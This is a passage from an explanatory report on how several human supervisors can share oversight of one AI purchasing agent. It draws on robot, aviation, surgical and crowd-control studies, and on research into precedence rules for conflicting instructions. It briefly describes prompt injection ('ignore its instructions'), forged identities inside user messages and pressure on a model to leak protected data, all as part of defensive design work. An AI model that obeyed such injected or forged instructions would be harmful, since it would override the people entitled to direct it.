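Supervisors also need to know what their colleagues are doing. Two experiments with robots tested how the division of work and the means of communication affect this. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 28 students worked in pairs to direct eight small robots. The robots had to carry two objects across a room and push them precisely into place. Each student held a tablet that showed the robots, the objects and any changes the partner was making.

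Every pair did the task twice. In one version, the students could divide the work as they liked and use every control. In the other, one student handled only the transport and the other only the final placement, each with a single type of control. Afterwards, the students ranked the two versions on standard scales for workload, awareness of the situation and trust. The published point totals work out as follows:

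| Students who ranked free roles higher on | Transport operator | Placement operator |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Concentration | 12 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Partner's trustworthiness | 10 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Robots' dependability | 10 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Fixed roles left the transport operator with little to do and poorly informed about the rest of the task. With free roles, whoever finished first usually helped the other. The median time fell from 10.6 to 7.9 minutes, though the difference was not statistically significant, and 25 of the 28 students preferred free roles. The two versions also differed in the available controls, but Patel and Pinciroli attribute the results to the roles, because students who could choose their controls picked the same ones anyway. This is a modest argument against dividing supervision strictly by subject, since a security officer who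 has no part in ordinary orders may be slow to understand an unusual one.

The second experiment compared talking with watching a screen. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had nine pairs of students direct nine robots in four rounds of up to eight minutes. In one round the students could not communicate. In another they could talk and gesture, but their tablets did not show their partner's actions. In a third they had to rely on the tablets, and in the last they could use both.

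Students rated the quantity and quality of their information highest when they could both talk and use the tablets, then with talk alone, then with the tablets alone, and lowest with no communication. They understood their partner's intentions best with talk alone, but followed their partner's actions best with both. They found the system most predictable and reliable with both, and more so with the tablets alone than with talk alone. They concentrated most with the tablets alone and least with both. Neither the six measures of workload nor the number of points scored differed significantly. Because the pairs improved from round to round, practice may have hidden a real difference in the scores.

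The results suggest that talking is better for conveying what someone intends to do. A shared screen can show the project lead that the budget holder has held a payment, but not that the budget holder is waiting for the bank to call back, unless someone adds a note. A screen may also drop older information. In Patel and colleagues' interface, the text log kept only the partner's last three actions, so a student who looked away for a while could miss earlier ones.

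It is doubtful how much of this applies to one AI system. Two people can split eight robots between them, but the three supervisors can't divide one purchasing agent that way. The students could see the robots move, whereas much of what a software agent does is invisible unless someone logs it. The students also gave commands almost constantly, while supervisors mostly watch and wait. Both experiments measured awareness and trust by asking students how they felt, and neither tested whether pairs noticed more errors. More trust is not necessarily an improvement, because a supervisor should trust the agent only as far as it deserves.

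### Handing over to the next supervisor

Supervisors who work in shifts need to pass information to people who weren't there. The best-known failure to do this led to the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the day shift had probably left a pump without its safety valve, with only a metal plate covering the opening. The night shift knew that the pump was due for maintenance but not that the valve was missing, and the paperwork on the valve wasn't in the control room. When the other pump failed that evening, the night shift started this one, and gas leaked out and exploded.

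Hospitals have studied handover more systematically. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a procedure called I-PASS in nine children's hospitals. Its name stands for the five parts of each handover, which translate fairly well to the purchasing agent:

| Part of I-PASS | For a patient | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
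| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which orders are risky or urgent |
| Patient summary | History and treatment so far | What the agent has done, and what instructions it still has |
| Action list | What to do, and by when | Whom to phone, and which payments to hold |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and how to respond | "If the supplier sends new bank details, stop the order" |
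| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The next supervisor repeats the main points |

Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Spoken handovers took about 2.5 minutes per patient, hardly longer than before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. But harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests the programme helped. The programme also included training and a campaign to keep staff using the procedure, so a company that copied only the five headings might gain less.

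The last part of I-PASS deals directly with the problem of assuming that someone knows. If the next supervisor says "so I can release the sensor payment tonight", the previous one can object at once. A written summary gives no such chance. But a conversation leaves nothing to consult at three in the morning, so supervisors need both. (Physical controls pose the extra problem of who is steering while they change hands.)

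Software can pass on some of this information automatically, but its designers have to choose what to keep. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces that one person saves and a colleague loads. A workspace contains the task's specifications, settings for data and tools, and the latest result with its earlier versions. It never includes conversations, the AI's reasoning or a log of its tool use. That suits a colleague who wants to rerun a report on new data, but a supervisor taking over the purchasing agent would also need to know why the previous supervisor rejected a supplier, which may appear only in a conversation.

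### Agents that ask around

An AI agent could also collect the facts that supervisors fail to share. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PeopleJoin. A person asks an agent a question whose answer may be spread across several colleagues' documents. The agent can read that person's documents, search short descriptions of what the colleagues know, and message them one at a time before putting together an answer. A language model simulates the colleagues, in fictional organisations of 2 to 20 people.

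The descriptions are sometimes vague or wrong. In 22% of the 500 test questions, the agent must deal with a person who lacks the information but knows who has it. In 25%, the information is split between people, and in 9% nobody has it. A second language model scored each answer 0, 50 or 100.

| Method, using GPT-4 Turbo | Average score | Messages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to ask, with written reflection | 54.8 | 9.0 |
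| Send everyone the same question once | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Ask nobody else | 19.2 | 4.1 |

Sending everyone the same question did much worse than asking selected people. The best agent scored 87.5 at recognising questions that nobody could answer, but only 38.0 when one person had to refer it to another. Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 of its imperfect answers. In 30% of them, the agent had failed to contact everyone relevant and gave a wrong answer. In another 20%, it had also missed people, but said that it couldn't get all the information. The second kind of failure is much less harmful for supervisors, because they know to keep looking. In 25%, the agent had worded its question so badly or so narrowly that people with the right information thought they had nothing to offer.

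To check the simulation, the researchers had a human play one of the colleagues in 100 of the tests. The agent scored 50 in those tests and 44 with only simulated colleagues, so the simulation does not seem to have made the task much easier. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. Every test starts with a question, which is a more lasting limitation for joint supervision. In the case of the three harmless facts, no supervisor suspects fraud, so nobody tells the agent to ask around. The company would need a standing instruction, for example to ask all three supervisors what they know about any supplier with a new bank account.

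### Memory with permissions

An agent that remembers what each supervisor tells it doesn't have to ask again, but it may reveal that information to people who shouldn't know it. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), existing multi-agent systems usually either share all memory, which leaks private information, or keep each agent's memory separate, which stops the agents from learning from one another.

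Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose something in between. Their system keeps two sets of links that can change over time: which users may use which agents, and which agents may use which resources, such as databases. It stores memories in small fragments, either privately for one user or in a shared store. Each fragment has a permanent label listing when it arose, the user, the agents that contributed and the resources they used. When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it may read a shared fragment *m* only if

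A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*).

The user must currently have access to every agent that helped create the fragment, and the agent must have access to every resource used to create it. Further rules can remove names or other details before the system stores a fragment or shows it to someone.

The researchers tested this with simulated users. In one test, five users with full access asked questions about news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, sharing memory cut calls to resources by up to 61%, while accuracy stayed above 90%. In another, four business roles had different permissions. Sharing again reduced the calls, but the researchers could not measure accuracy because the questions were open-ended and had no right answers. In the last test, the researchers gradually granted permissions and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached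 only the agents and resources they were permitted to use at the time. Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that the language models in the system could still occasionally breach its policies.

Saving calls is useful, but it is little evidence that supervisors catch more errors. The permission rule could even create a hidden profile. Suppose each supervisor has their own agent, and the security officer's agent learns about the supplier's new account from a confidential fraud database. The budget holder's agent has no access to that database, so the rule withholds this information from the one person who can stop the payment. The system would have to store a less revealing version, such as "do not pay this supplier before speaking to security", without the link to the database, and someone would have to decide that this version is safe to share. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection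 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that access control alone does not settle who may turn private information into common memory, or on what evidence.

How the restrictions are enforced also matters. *AIM* (2026) blocks private memories at the point of retrieval, so the language model never receives another user's private information and can't be persuaded to reveal it. This seems safer than relying on the model's discretion, which benchmarks such as Muses-Bench test. *GateMem* (2026) tests shared memory in 91 long scenarios with several people, using 2,218 hidden checks. It found a consistent tension between giving people useful answers, keeping information from those without permission and forgetting what someone has asked the system to delete. A dishonest supervisor could also use deletion to remove evidence.

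### One view for everyone, or separate views

The simplest way to avoid hidden profiles is to show all three supervisors everything. This also makes coordination easier, because each supervisor can see when a colleague has already put an order on hold. But a shared display also causes correlated errors, because all three supervisors miss whatever it leaves out. Separately designed displays would make it less likely that all three miss the same fact, although a supervisor who saw it might still have to tell the others.

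Showing every supervisor the same information also weakens independent judgment, as the experiments on blinded double checks suggest. And some information has to stay confidential. If the security officer suspects that the project lead is working with the thief, sharing that suspicion with every supervisor would warn the project lead. If everyone has full access, a thief can see everything by breaking into just one supervisor's account.

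The company does not have to treat all information alike, though. It can share facts early and opinions late:

| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the order, such as payment terms and new bank details | All three supervisors | Before they vote |
| Each supervisor's verdict and reasons | All three supervisors | After everyone has voted |
| Investigations of staff, and personal data | Only those who need it | As soon as they need it |

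This arrangement should make hidden profiles less likely while keeping the votes independent, but that is an inference from separate lines of research. None of the studies above tested the arrangement with people supervising an AI agent. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that people judge later information in favour of their first choice, which also supports showing everyone the facts before they form a preference. But more facts take longer to read, and a supervisor with forty fields on the screen may overlook the one about the bank account.

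Confidential investigations remain difficult, because if the security officer holds an order without giving a reason, the project lead may guess why. The company can make such holds less revealing by also holding a few randomly chosen orders for routine checks, though some deliveries will then be late.

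## When two people control one machine at the same time

A purchasing agent can hold an order for a day while its supervisors decide, but there is no time for a vote in an aeroplane close to the ground. If both pilots move their controls at once, the aircraft has to turn two commands into one almost immediately, and do so again a moment later.

Engineers have three basic ways to handle commands from two people at once, and airliners use all three. The machine can merge the commands, for example by adding or averaging them. It can follow one person's commands and ignore the other's. Or only one person can have control at a time, and must take an explicit step to hand it over.

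### Adding, averaging and taking priority

In an Airbus A320, each pilot has a sidestick, a short control lever beside the seat. The two sticks send electronic signals to the flight computers and aren't mechanically linked to each other, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Only one pilot should fly at a time. If both use their sticks, the computers add the two commands and cap the result at the most one stick can command, according to FlyByWire's *Lateral Console*, part of an unofficial manual for flight simulators. Two green lights then come on, and a recorded voice says "dual input".

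Suppose one pilot commands 10 degrees nose up and the other 6 degrees nose down. The aircraft receives 10 − 6 = 4 degrees nose up, which neither pilot chose. If the first pilot is trying to avoid the ground and the second is trying to avoid a stall, 4 degrees may be too little to clear the ground but enough to cause the stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

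If full deflection is 16 degrees, the different rules give these results:

| First pilot | Second pilot | Added | Averaged | First pilot has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 up | 6 down | 4 up | 2 up | 10 up |
| 8 up | 8 up | 16 up | 8 up | 8 up |
| 8 up | Nothing | 8 up | 4 up | 8 up |
| Nothing | 8 up | 8 up | 4 up | Nothing |

Adding the two pilots' inputs makes them overcorrect when they agree. Averaging the inputs avoids this, but it halves the command of a pilot who acts alone, unless the computers leave out the idle stick. Giving one pilot priority always produces a command that somebody chose, but in the last row the pilot with priority is doing nothing, so the other pilot's correction has no effect.

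Airbus reduces this last problem by letting either pilot take priority with a button on the stick. The last pilot to press and hold the button has priority, and the computers ignore the other stick, according to a post in *A320 Dual input and side-stick priority*, a thread on a pilots' forum. If a stick has jammed, the other pilot needs to hold the button for only about half a minute before the priority becomes permanent. A red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control, and a voice announces which side has priority, according to A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*.

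The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) made some of this a legal requirement in the United States for a newer model, the A321neo XLR, because the agency's ordinary rules did not cover sidesticks. Either pilot must be able to correct or override the other without creating a new danger, and the cockpit must show the status of the controls in a way that doesn't confuse the crew. The FAA did not prescribe how the computers should combine two commands.

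### When both pilots act at once

Many other airliners have control columns or wheels with a mechanical link, so each pilot can feel the other's movements. BEA's *Dual inputs*, an article by the French air accident investigators, shows that dual inputs happen on these aircraft too, although people in aviation long thought they happened only with unlinked sidesticks. At one airline, the rate in 2022 was 0.4 per 1,000 flights on Boeing 777s, which have linked controls, and 0.44 on Airbus aircraft. The two figures may not cover quite the same events, since the airline found the Boeing cases by searching flight data, while the Airbus figure comes from reports.

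Most of those on the 777s were brief. The pilot who was flying began a movement, and the other pilot joined in for a moment. The BEA also describes three serious cases:

- Near Paris in 2022, the co-pilot of a 777 broke off a landing, and the nose rose so fast that the captain pushed it down. Both pilots worked the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds they pulled so hard against each other that the link between their columns released, as it should when one column jams. In that state, a 777 averages the positions of the two columns. The crew regained control and landed after a second approach.
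- Near Sydney in 2014, the captain of an ATR 72 thought the aircraft was going too fast and took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot. The co-pilot, who didn't know this, pushed the other way. The manoeuvre overloaded the aircraft, damaged its tail and injured a member of the cabin crew.
- In French Polynesia in 2022, the two pilots of another ATR 72 both made inputs for about ten seconds during a rough landing attempt. They continued even after the captain had announced that he was taking the controls.

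In all three cases, the captain was monitoring the co-pilot and reacted instinctively to what seemed an imminent danger. The only protection against dual inputs on these aircraft is the rule that pilots must announce when they take control, and the BEA considers that rule fragile under stress. Australia's investigators, the ATSB, told the European regulator that training pilots does not address a design's vulnerability to dual inputs. It seems wise to back up such a rule with a warning, because people are most likely to forget the rule when they have the least time.

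Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The six events that the BEA's summary lists as leading to the accident do not include simultaneous inputs, although people often mention sidesticks in connection with it. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure, and the monitoring pilot noticed the deviation late. The crew recognised neither the approaching stall nor the stall itself, so they did nothing that could have saved the aircraft.

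*Case Study Air France 447*, on the pilots' website Code7700, argues that linked sticks would have shown the pilots that they were making contrary inputs, and so why the aircraft was not responding as they expected. This is an opinion, not a finding of the investigation, but it is plausible because a pilot who can feel the other stick may notice sooner that a colleague is pulling the nose up. Linked sticks might not have been enough, though, since the pilots near Paris and Sydney had linked controls and still worked against each other.

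### Sharing a surgical robot

Both pilots of an airliner are qualified to fly it. When an experienced surgeon teaches a beginner, it makes more sense to give their commands different weights:

*u* = α*u*₁ + (1 − α)*u*₂

Here *u*₁ is the mentor's command, *u*₂ is the trainee's and *u* is what the robot does. The number α, the *dominance factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the mentor has full control, at 0 the trainee does, and at 0.5 the robot follows the average of their commands. A mentor can start with a high α and lower it as the trainee improves.

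Suppose the instrument should move 2 mm to the right. The mentor moves their control the correct 2 mm, but the trainee moves theirs 10 mm. With α = 0.75, the instrument moves 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 mm. With α = 0.25, it moves 8 mm. To bring the instrument back to the intended 2 mm, the mentor would have to move their control about 0.7 mm to the left of its starting point when α is 0.75, but 22 mm when α is 0.25. The mentor's corrections therefore have the least effect when the trainee has the most control, so a mentor who hands over most of the control also needs an override, like the Airbus button.

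Nudehi, Mukherjee and Ghodoussi (2005), in *A shared-control approach to haptic interface design for minimally invasive telesurgical training*, proposed a way for the two surgeons to feel when their movements differ. Each holds a control that pushes back with a force proportional to the difference, and the force is larger for the person with less authority. If the mentor has three times the trainee's authority, the trainee feels three times as much force as the mentor, which pulls the trainee's hand towards the mentor's movement.

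This supplies the information that is missing between two unlinked sidesticks. A beginner can learn by following the mentor's hand, then gradually take over the work without changing machines. Experiments are needed to test whether beginners actually learn better this way, because they might come to rely on the pull and do worse once it is gone.

### A crowd with one keyboard

Merging commands becomes harder when there are more people and they don't know each other. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) describes Legion, a system that let a changing group of anonymous online workers control one program or robot together. It could combine their key presses and mouse clicks in five ways:

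- *Solo*: one worker has control, and nobody takes over if that person leaves.
- *Mob*: every command goes through in the order of arrival.
- *Vote*: once a second, the most popular command goes through. Workers who have agreed with the crowd in the past have more influence.
- *Active*: a randomly chosen worker has control until they do nothing for five seconds, and then another one gets it.
- *Leader*: every second, control goes to the worker whose commands have agreed most with the crowd's.

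In one task, the workers drove a small wheeled webcam around some obstacles to a tea kettle. In the other, they copied a handwritten table into an online spreadsheet. Each method had ten attempts of at most ten minutes:

| Method | Robot: successes | Robot: average time | Spreadsheet: successes | Spreadsheet: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 | 56 s | Not tested | |
| Mob | 8 | 206 s | Not tested | |
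| Vote | 8 | 232 s | 0 | |
| Active | 10 | 166 s | 9 | 100 s |
| Leader | 10 | 102 s | 9 | 78 s |

When the crowd voted, it seemed unable to keep to a consistent strategy even though there was only one general path to the kettle, and sending at most one command a second slowed the robot further. Voting did even worse with the spreadsheet, where people found it especially hard to settle on one plan because they could fill in the cells in any order and had many more keys to choose from. The two methods that always succeeded with the robot put one person in charge at a time and replaced them when necessary. Choosing the leader by agreement instead of at random made the robot significantly faster, but the difference for the spreadsheet could easily be due to chance.

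Three local students who drove the robot themselves needed only 46 seconds on average. Solo attempts by online workers usually failed because the worker left, so the crowd's advantage over a single online worker was mainly that someone was always there. A company that can rely on one competent person to stay at the controls may gain little from adding others.

Legion measured agreement with the *cosine similarity* between a worker's mix of commands and the crowd's. If 80% of the crowd's commands are "forward" and 20% are "right", someone who only presses "forward" scores 0.97 and someone who only presses "left" scores 0. This works well for excluding careless or malicious people as long as most of the crowd is right, but it would be a bad way to choose between the supervisors of a purchasing agent. A security officer who alone knew about a forged account would disagree with everyone else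 and lose control just when she needed it.

Some workers emailed Lasecki and colleagues to complain that the program was not following their instructions, and the team suspects that people who felt ignored gave up earlier. But when an early version showed workers which command the crowd had chosen, they copied it because their bonus depended on agreement. Showing people what their colleagues do makes them less independent, as it also does in double checks.

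A crowd can succeed even with crude rules if mistakes do little harm. Many thousands of people once played a single game of Pokémon together over the internet by entering button presses, and eventually finished it. Bigham, Lasecki and Wobbrock (2015) mention this example but note that research had focused mostly on getting collective control to work at all, and less on its benefits and drawbacks.

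### The crash near Nogales

Passing control explicitly from one person to another can also go wrong, though it seems simpler than merging their inputs. On 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection had been using it to watch the Mexican border. Nobody was hurt, but it came down within 100 yards of a house.

The crew flew it from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot sat at one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was flying the aircraft or operating the camera. At the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. At the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever was usually in that position.

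That night, the pilot's console froze, so the pilot switched control to the camera console. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which required matching the two consoles' levers before switching. The lever on the camera console was still in the middle position, so the fuel shut off as soon as that console took control.

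The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The new console's main display did not show the engine data, because a camera operator has no use for them. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. The crew believed that the second console had frozen too, so they cut the radio link. This should have made the aircraft climb and circle on its own until they could reconnect, but without an engine it sank out of radio range. Flight data later showed that the second console had been working. If the pilot had recognised the problem quickly, the crew should have been able to restart the engine.

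Other people could have prevented this. The checklist called for a pilot at each console during a switch, but the Border Patrol agent had left the room and nobody took the second seat. The pilot had only 27 hours on this type of aircraft and was allowed to fly it only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building. The instructor arrived and saw that the controls were in the wrong position, but it was too late.

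The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) names the unused checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause. It also rightly criticises the lever with two functions, because a crew had made a similar mistake in 2004, when the engine of a closely related Coast Guard aircraft stopped after a switch between operating positions. That crew restarted the engine. After the Nogales crash, someone proposed blocking any transfer while the levers on the two consoles were set differently. This seems much safer than relying on the checklist, which a hurried pilot can skip.

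### Commands to a software agent

None of these machines was a software agent, and the purchasing company can't simply copy their rules, because most commands to its agent have no sensible average. If the project lead asks for 40 sensors from one supplier and the budget holder asks for 40 from another, adding the commands produces an order for 80 sensors, and no supplier is halfway between the two. Spending limits can be averaged, but the average may not be the right limit. If the project lead sets a limit of €20,000 and the budget holder sets one of €10,000, the average of €15,000 exceeds the budget holder's limit. The agent can respect both limits by following the lower one. Supervisors can therefore set limits at the same time without much trouble, unless the combined limits leave nothing the agent can buy.

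An agent that follows each command as it arrives is using Legion's mob method. Suppose the project lead tells the agent to replace a slow sensor supplier. The agent cancels the old order, and then the budget holder tells it to make no more purchases this week. Each command is reasonable, but the company ends up with no sensors. It is probably better, as in Legion, to let one supervisor direct a task from start to finish. The others can still set limits or stop the agent.

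Supervisors can also duplicate each other's work, like two pilots who both pull the nose up. If the project lead and the budget holder both notice that the company is 40 sensors short, each may tell the agent to buy 40 more. Commands that state a target, such as "Bring the stock to 100, including sensors on order", avoid this because they do no harm when the agent receives them twice. The software can also reject a command if the sender's screen was out of date when they gave it, and ask them to look again.

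Passing control of the agent needs the same care as switching consoles. Say the project lead's settings allow payments only to accounts that someone has confirmed by phone. The budget holder, who usually only reads reports, has never turned this setting on. If the budget holder takes over and the agent adopts their settings, it may start paying unconfirmed accounts without anyone having decided that it should. The software should list any differences between the two supervisors' settings and refuse the transfer until they have resolved them. The first supervisor should keep control until the second accepts it, so that someone is always in charge. If the person in control stops responding, a named deputy can take over, much as Legion replaced inactive workers.

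Unlike an aircraft, the company's agent can usually stop while people talk. If two supervisors give conflicting commands, the agent can pause and show both commands to both people. This alerts them to the conflict, as the dual-input warning does for pilots, and also gives them time to think. It works only if the agent recognises the conflict, which is easy with two sidesticks but can be hard with two written instructions. An agent that defends a computer network during an attack may not have time to pause, so the company would have to decide beforehand whose commands the agent should follow.

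## Conflicting instructions to a language-model agent

Suppose a project lead tells a purchasing agent to immediately buy 40 pressure sensors from the only supplier that can deliver by Friday. Before the agent places the order, the budget holder freezes all spending until the end of the month, and then the security officer bars the supplier because one of its emails looks forged. All three have the right to instruct the agent, but it can't follow all their instructions. It needs a *precedence rule* for choosing which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

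### Five precedence rules

Suppose the project lead has the highest rank of the three. Five simple rules then give these results:

| Rule | What the agent does at 9:40 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank | Buys from the barred supplier | The most senior person may know least about the danger |
| Authority by subject | Waits for the freeze to end, then buys from another supplier | Some questions belong to two subjects, or to none |
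| Latest instruction | Buys nothing | Anyone can win by repeating themselves |
| Most cautious instruction | Buys nothing | One person can block everything |
| Pause and ask | Buys nothing until the three agree | It takes time, and the agent has to notice the conflict |

Four of the five rules stop the purchase at 9:40, so a company that tested only this case would learn little about how the rules differ. At 9:45, the project lead writes, "This is urgent, please go ahead." Under the latest-instruction rule, the agent now buys from the barred supplier, although the only change is who wrote last.

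That rule makes sense for one person, whose latest message is the best evidence of what they want. With several people, it should apply only when the conflicting instructions come from the same person. The project lead could then change the number of sensors, but could not lift the budget holder's freeze.

Following the highest-ranked person works when senior people know at least as much as their juniors, but here only the security officer has studied the email. Giving her the highest rank would fix this, but she would then also decide which sensor to buy.

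Authority by subject resembles the matrix organisation, which also has several lines of command. It works well in the Monday conflict because each instruction clearly belongs to one person's subject. It works less well if the supplier offers to hold the sensors for a deposit of €500. The deposit is spending, but without it the project may miss its deadline, so the budget holder and the project lead could each claim the decision.

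The most cautious instruction is sometimes hard to identify. If the sensors are for a gas alarm, going without them may be more dangerous than overspending.

Whether the agent should pause to ask which instruction to follow depends on how likely it is to guess correctly. Suppose it would pick the right instruction 90% of the time, and a wrong choice costs €2,000. Guessing then costs €200 on average, so asking is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. If the agent would be right 99% of the time, the delay would have to cost less than €20. People may also stop reading the questions carefully if the agent asks too many.

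The company would probably do best to combine the rules. Where the company has put one supervisor in charge of a subject, the agent could follow that supervisor's instructions on it. It could also stop at once when any supervisor tells it to, and ask about everything else. It should tell all three supervisors about each conflict, including those it can settle itself.

### Why models find this hard

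Chat software passes a conversation to a language model as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. System messages usually contain instructions from the business that set up the model, user messages contain what people write, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this message format has no separate roles for different users. The software therefore gives everyone's messages the same user role and adds their names as text.

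This makes identity easy to forge. If the project lead's message contains the line "Budget holder: the freeze is over", the model has to work out from the text whether the budget holder wrote it.

Training adds to the problem. Developers first train a model on examples that pair one request with one good answer. They then usually have people compare answers, and train the model to score high on a single scale of quality. Yang and colleagues argue that this merges different people's wishes into one objective. The project lead would score "I have placed the order" high and the other two supervisors would score it low, but a single score can't show which of them gain from the answer and which lose.

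In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, mainly as a defence against hidden commands, such as text in a web page that tells the agent to ignore its instructions. They trained models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as a web search. This method ranks channels, so it doesn't help when three colleagues write through the same one. But the company can use the hierarchy by putting its precedence rule in the system message, where no supervisor should be able to override it.

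How well that works depends on the model. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how 14 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) handle conflicting instructions from the operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool and a saved note. The tests varied only how the instructions arrived. In one scenario, each source asked for a different capitalization style in a piece of code.

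When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model. They followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time when the same instructions came in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model usually followed the later instruction, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy if they took any action.

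So the software that collects the supervisors' messages may set a precedence rule without anyone intending it. If it combines the messages in alphabetical order by role, "budget holder" comes before "project lead" and "security officer", which gives the freeze an advantage.

Labelling the instructions with priorities helped some models, especially when they reasoned before answering. One 9-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the stated priorities 73% of the time when it answered directly and 91% when it reasoned first. But no model reliably reached 95%, even with only two levels of priority. Laddha and colleagues also cite a study in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did.

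A keyword search found that at most 3% of the replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. This casts doubt on relying on an agent to pause and ask when instructions conflict, though a standing instruction to report conflicts might raise the figure. The largest model tested had 122 billion parameters, and none of the instructions came from colleagues with different jobs, so the strongest models may well do better with the three supervisors.

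### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and also uses in training, Claude should generally give most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, though this is not a strict ranking. When there are several users, an operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them, and one user may have authority in some areas but not in others. In the constitution's example, one user is in charge of a project's design and another is in charge of resources, which is close to the division between the project lead and the budget holder.

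OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds on the model, then those of the user. When two instructions have the same level of authority, the later one prevails. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow this chain rather than independently pursue the company's broader goal of benefiting humanity.

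If all three supervisors write to the purchasing agent as users, these documents give different results. Anthropic's text allows authority to be divided by subject, but only if the operator has explained who decides what. OpenAI's text leads to the latest-instruction rule, which suits a single user who changes their mind but here lets the project lead cancel the freeze at 9:45.

The company can avoid the difference by writing its own rule at the operator or developer level, which both documents rank above users. The rule might let only the budget holder lift a spending freeze and only the security officer readmit a barred supplier, and require the agent to ask when it is unsure who should decide. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so the company would still have to test whether the model follows the rule.

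When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it kept members' personal memories out of them. This protects private information but doesn't settle whose instruction ChatGPT should follow when members disagree.

### How Muses-Bench tests an agent with several users

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to measure how models cope with several principals. They describe the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that gives the highest value of

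Σ *w*ᵢ · *U*ᵢ(*a*), summed over all users *i*,

from the actions that the rules permit. *U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i*, given that person's private information and authority, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that user. The rules impose two kinds of limit. Under the *precedence constraint*, the agent may not satisfy someone with less authority at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more. Under the *access constraint*, it may reveal private information only to people with permission.

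The precedence constraint changes the answer in the Monday conflict. Suppose the project lead has a weight of 5 and the other two have 3 each, and each person gets a utility of 1 if the agent does what they asked and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted sum is 5 for buying and 3 + 3 = 6 for waiting, so the agent would wait if it only maximised the sum. But waiting satisfies two people at the expense of someone with more authority, which the constraint forbids, so the agent must buy. Choosing weights when nobody has a fixed rank is a separate problem of combining preferences.

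Muses-Bench turns this into three tasks:

- *Instruction following* has two parts. In 304 scenarios, the model selects which requests to accept, given an overall goal and each person's authority. In another 555, it carries out requests with features that a program can check, such as a limit of 100 words. The requests are compatible in 187 of these and conflict in 368.
- *Access control* puts the model in charge of protected information, such as a salary database, in 216 scenarios. Some users without permission claim to have it, apply pressure or play a role.
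- *Meeting coordination* asks the model to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 scenarios, people state their availability at the start. In the others, the model has to ask.

The score for selecting requests is *F*₁ = 2*c* / (*s* + *v*), where *s* is the number of requests the model accepts, *v* is the number it should accept and *c* is the number it correctly accepts. Suppose the purchasing agent correctly accepts the freeze and the ban on the supplier, but also wrongly accepts the order to buy. It scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100. But it is about to make a purchase that the freeze and the ban both prohibit, so a high average score does not rule out serious mistakes.

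Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. These are the results for five of them, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility for authorised users | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
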